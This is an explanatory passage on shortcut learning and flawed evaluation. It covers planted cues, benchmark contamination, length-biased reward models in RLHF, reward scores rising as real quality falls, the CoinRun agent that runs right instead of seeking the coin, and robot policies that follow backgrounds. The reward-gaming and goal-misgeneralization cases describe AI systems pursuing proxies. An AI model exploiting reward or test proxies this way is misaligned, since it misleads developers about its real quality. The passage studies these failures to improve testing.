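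The third possibility is a program that generates unlimited new tasks. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. The networks wrote out every step before the answer. In six experiments, the researchers planted a cue in these steps, such as an intermediate result that always equalled the final answer in training. They then generated expressions in which the cue no longer matched the correct answer, and counted how often the network gave the answer predicted from the cue.

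| Planted cue | Accuracy, same generator | Accuracy, cue broken | Answers that follow the broken cue | Accuracy of a network that cannot see the cue, cue broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an early step | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number inside the calculation | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Answer at an odd or even position in the text | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The network in the last column solves each part of the calculation without access to the rest. Its high scores show that the altered expressions were not too hard.

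Yang and colleagues also explain why a guarantee for in-distribution data favours the shortcut. Suppose a rule takes *L* bits to describe and gets all *n* training examples right. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on P is at most

$$\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit on the error rate is 0.72% for an intended rule of 100 bits and 0.38% for a shortcut of 50 bits. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data would choose the shortcut, which also has the better guarantee. Real training only approximates such a learner, but the planted cues had the predicted effect.

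### When nobody knows what the model has read

Testers need to know what a model's training data contained before they can call a test out-of-distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that a pretrained model's training data may already have included the test data. The model's score then depends on how much the test data differ from the pretraining and fine-tuning data combined, so a good score on a supposedly new dataset may not show that the model generalises beyond its training data.

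Developers try to remove benchmark questions from their training data, but they mostly search for matching strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for examples that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. No standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of these matches. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in one of the training sets, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

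This search was possible because Olmo's developers publish their data. For other models, testers have to infer what the data contained. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) cites studies in which tests of whether a model was trained on a given text often did no better than guessing. *OODBench* (2026) finds little overlap between its images and the training data of open models, and uses this as indirect evidence about closed models. The inference works only if the closed models were trained on similar data.

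Test data collected after a model's training ended cannot contain exact copies of its training data, but they may still come from a source the model was trained on. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that time-series forecasting models did somewhat better on Wikipedia traffic, which one pretraining collection included, even when the test data came from a later period. The association is modest and may have other explanations, and nobody outside the developers can verify when a model's training data end.

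A tester who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can partly avoid this difficulty by writing new cases in which the cue points to the wrong label. These cases can come from a familiar source, as long as the model has not memorised their answers.

### Reward models and the length of answers

Developers often want a language model to give answers that people like, which no fixed answer key can define. They therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

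$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Before using a reward model to train a language model, developers test it on held-out pairs of answers, checking how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If raters tend to choose longer answers, they do so in both the training and held-out pairs, so a reward model can do well on both by favouring length.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of answers from a dataset released by Anthropic and tested them on 5,000 others. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. They also trained a corrected version of each reward model. To do this, they trained a small second network to predict the reward model's score from length alone, then trained the reward model further to make its scores as uncorrelated as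 possible with that prediction.

| Reward model | All held-out pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

On pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary Gemma model did slightly worse than guessing. The corrected model got 66.4% of these pairs right, so they contained enough information for a much better score, even if they were harder than the other pairs.

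The ordinary Qwen model is slightly more accurate than the corrected model across all pairs, but on a test of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. It also depends on how often raters prefer the longer answer. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, the corrected model would lead whenever the longer answer won in fewer than about 55% of pairs. At 50%, it would lead by 69.7% to 68.8%.

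Length is sometimes a valid cue for quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often like detailed answers, which tend to be longer. To separate length from quality, *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or wordy, so a reward model should not prefer a wrong answer because the correct one has a different length. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A rule that always chose the longer answer would score 0% on these pairs.

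Such cues can come from raters, but they can also arise when developers take the preferred and rejected answers from two different models, as some do. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length showed which answer was preferred in pairs from Qwen and Gemma models, but not in pairs from Olmo 2 models. Other cues can remain after correcting for length, since formatting may be enough to tell two models' answers apart.

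The strength of the length cue varies. In *PIKA* (2025), which had five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, the longest answer scored highest for only 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length was not the main influence, and some of that correlation may reflect better answers being longer.

### Training a language model against a flawed reward

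A reward model's held-out accuracy is measured on answers that people have compared. Optimising a language model against the reward model then favours answers with high scores, including any that don't deserve them, so the language model's new answers come from a different distribution.

Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's quality plus *b* times its length. Quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and we measure each in standard deviations. If we generate eight answers and keep the one with the highest score, its expected quality and length above the average are

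$$\frac{1.42}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1.42\,b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

With *b* = 0.5, the selected answer is on average 1.27 standard deviations better and 0.64 standard deviations longer. A reward model without the length bias would select answers that are 1.42 standard deviations better and no longer than average.

To test the effect on real language models, Zhao and colleagues had each reward model choose the better answer in 8,000 pairs and trained a language model on those choices. With the Qwen reward models, answers averaged 1,089 characters after training with the ordinary version and 757 with the corrected one. GPT-4 compared these answers with answers from before the training. With an adjustment for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, the language model trained with the ordinary version won 58.6% of comparisons, and the one trained with the corrected version won 62.2%.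 The Gemma results followed the same pattern, with averages of 1,135 and 773 characters and win rates of 57.4% and 59.5%.

The reward model that was slightly better on held-out Qwen pairs led to longer answers that won less often. The difference in length is much clearer than the difference in quality, which another model judged.

As training continues, a model's score can keep rising after its real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained to satisfy written marking criteria for medical questions and tested on a separate set of health questions. Its score under the training criteria kept rising to 72%, while a stricter measure of quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. Earlier work had found the same pattern when the score came from a trained reward model instead of written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* does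 not show that length was responsible.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The game generates its levels automatically, so testers can always make new ones. In each level, the agent starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and collecting it ends the level.

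An agent that goes for the coin and one that goes to the end of the level earn the same reward on every level the level generator can make. Testing on new levels can show whether an agent gets past unfamiliar obstacles, but no number of them can show which of the two goals it has learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

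The success rate alone would overstate the agent's ability, since an agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to go to the wall, since the coin lay next to a wall in training. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it had apparently learned to keep moving right.

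Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over a fairly large area.

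If only 2% of test levels had randomly placed coins, testers would have to score those levels separately to detect the shortcut, as they would with other rare exceptions in a held-out set.

### Robots that follow the background

Newer robot policies start from pretrained models that process images and text, and are then trained to carry out spoken or written instructions. In principle, this should make them follow the words. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested whether the policies follow a visual cue instead.

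In one experiment, a real robot had to place a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. Every training example for the left target had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and every one for the right target had a green cup and no towel. A policy could therefore complete every training task without using the instruction.

The in-distribution test kept these combinations. The crossed test swapped them, so the robot might have to put a green cup with no towel behind it on the left. The researchers also recorded the shortcut rate, the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue instead of the instructed one. Two simulated tasks used the camera angle and the background colour as cues. The table gives results for π0, for a much smaller policy called SmolVLA, and for SmolVLA-V1, a variant built on an older image-and-text model.

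| Task and cue | Policy | In-distribution success | Crossed success | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bowls, camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Simulated block, background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Real cup, cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Real cup, colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
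| | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

With the simulated block, π0 and SmolVLA both did very well in-distribution and almost always failed the crossed test. Only π0 failed by attempting the task associated with the background. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, so its low success rate (5%) must have another cause, such as difficulty moving correctly in an unfamiliar scene. This difference shows up in the shortcut rate but not in the success rates.

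The real-robot results come from one trained policy per condition, each tested in 40 crossed trials. They are strong evidence about those policies, but not about how often a newly trained policy would behave the same way. Every experiment also had only two tasks and a cue that matched them perfectly, which makes shortcuts more likely than in a varied dataset.

Gerigk and colleagues then changed the training so that the visual features became a less stable guide to the task. On the simulated bowls, π0's crossed success rose to 48% and its shortcut rate fell to zero, while in-distribution success stayed at about 70%. The larger policy π0.5 kept a shortcut rate of about 90% in one of three training runs, so the same data and method can produce very different policies. They used crossed results to decide how strongly to apply the method, and how to decide this from in-distribution data alone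 remains an open problem.

### Whether scale and broad pretraining help

Broad pretraining should help because web text contains many cases in which a cue or the intended feature appears without the other. A pretrained model may therefore already represent the intended feature well. Fine-tuning can still lead the model to rely on the cue if both predict the labels in the fine-tuning data.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of several sizes on 128 language-inference examples and tested them on other datasets, including HANS and PAWS, in which sentences can share most of their words but differ in meaning. The table gives average accuracy over three runs after fine-tuning on SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

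| Model (parameters) | SNLI, in-distribution | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 94.2% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 90.6% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 80.4% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0% | 66.7% | 69.6% |

The largest model in each family did best on HANS, which suggests that scale helps. But OPT's accuracy on PAWS stayed at chance as the model grew more than tenfold. The largest OPT and OLMo2 models are similar in size but differ by 20 points on PAWS, so something other than size must matter. A model that averages 58.8% on HANS could also still rely heavily on word overlap, as BERT did with an average of about 55%.

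In the robot experiments, SmolVLA, which was pretrained on robot actions, had a shortcut rate of 0% with the simulated block. When the researchers reset the part that produces actions and trained it from scratch, the rate was 100%. This is direct evidence that relevant pretraining can prevent a shortcut. But π0, a much larger model also pretrained on actions, followed the background every time. In another comparison, the policy built from the image-and-text model with the best general benchmark scores had a high shortcut rate.

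*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, tested large language models for six types of shortcut and found that they also relied on shortcuts to varying degrees. In earlier work, networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on image backgrounds than those trained on nine classes, but still used them.

Pretraining therefore helps in some cases, but a model's size and general ability are poor guides to whether it has learned a particular shortcut. The models in these comparisons are small by current standards, and Boglioni and colleagues do not know whether the trends continue at larger sizes. Better scores from larger models on old tests would not answer that question, because the models may have been trained on those tests. HANS has been public since 2019, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether even OPT and OLMo2 had been pretrained on the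 test sets.
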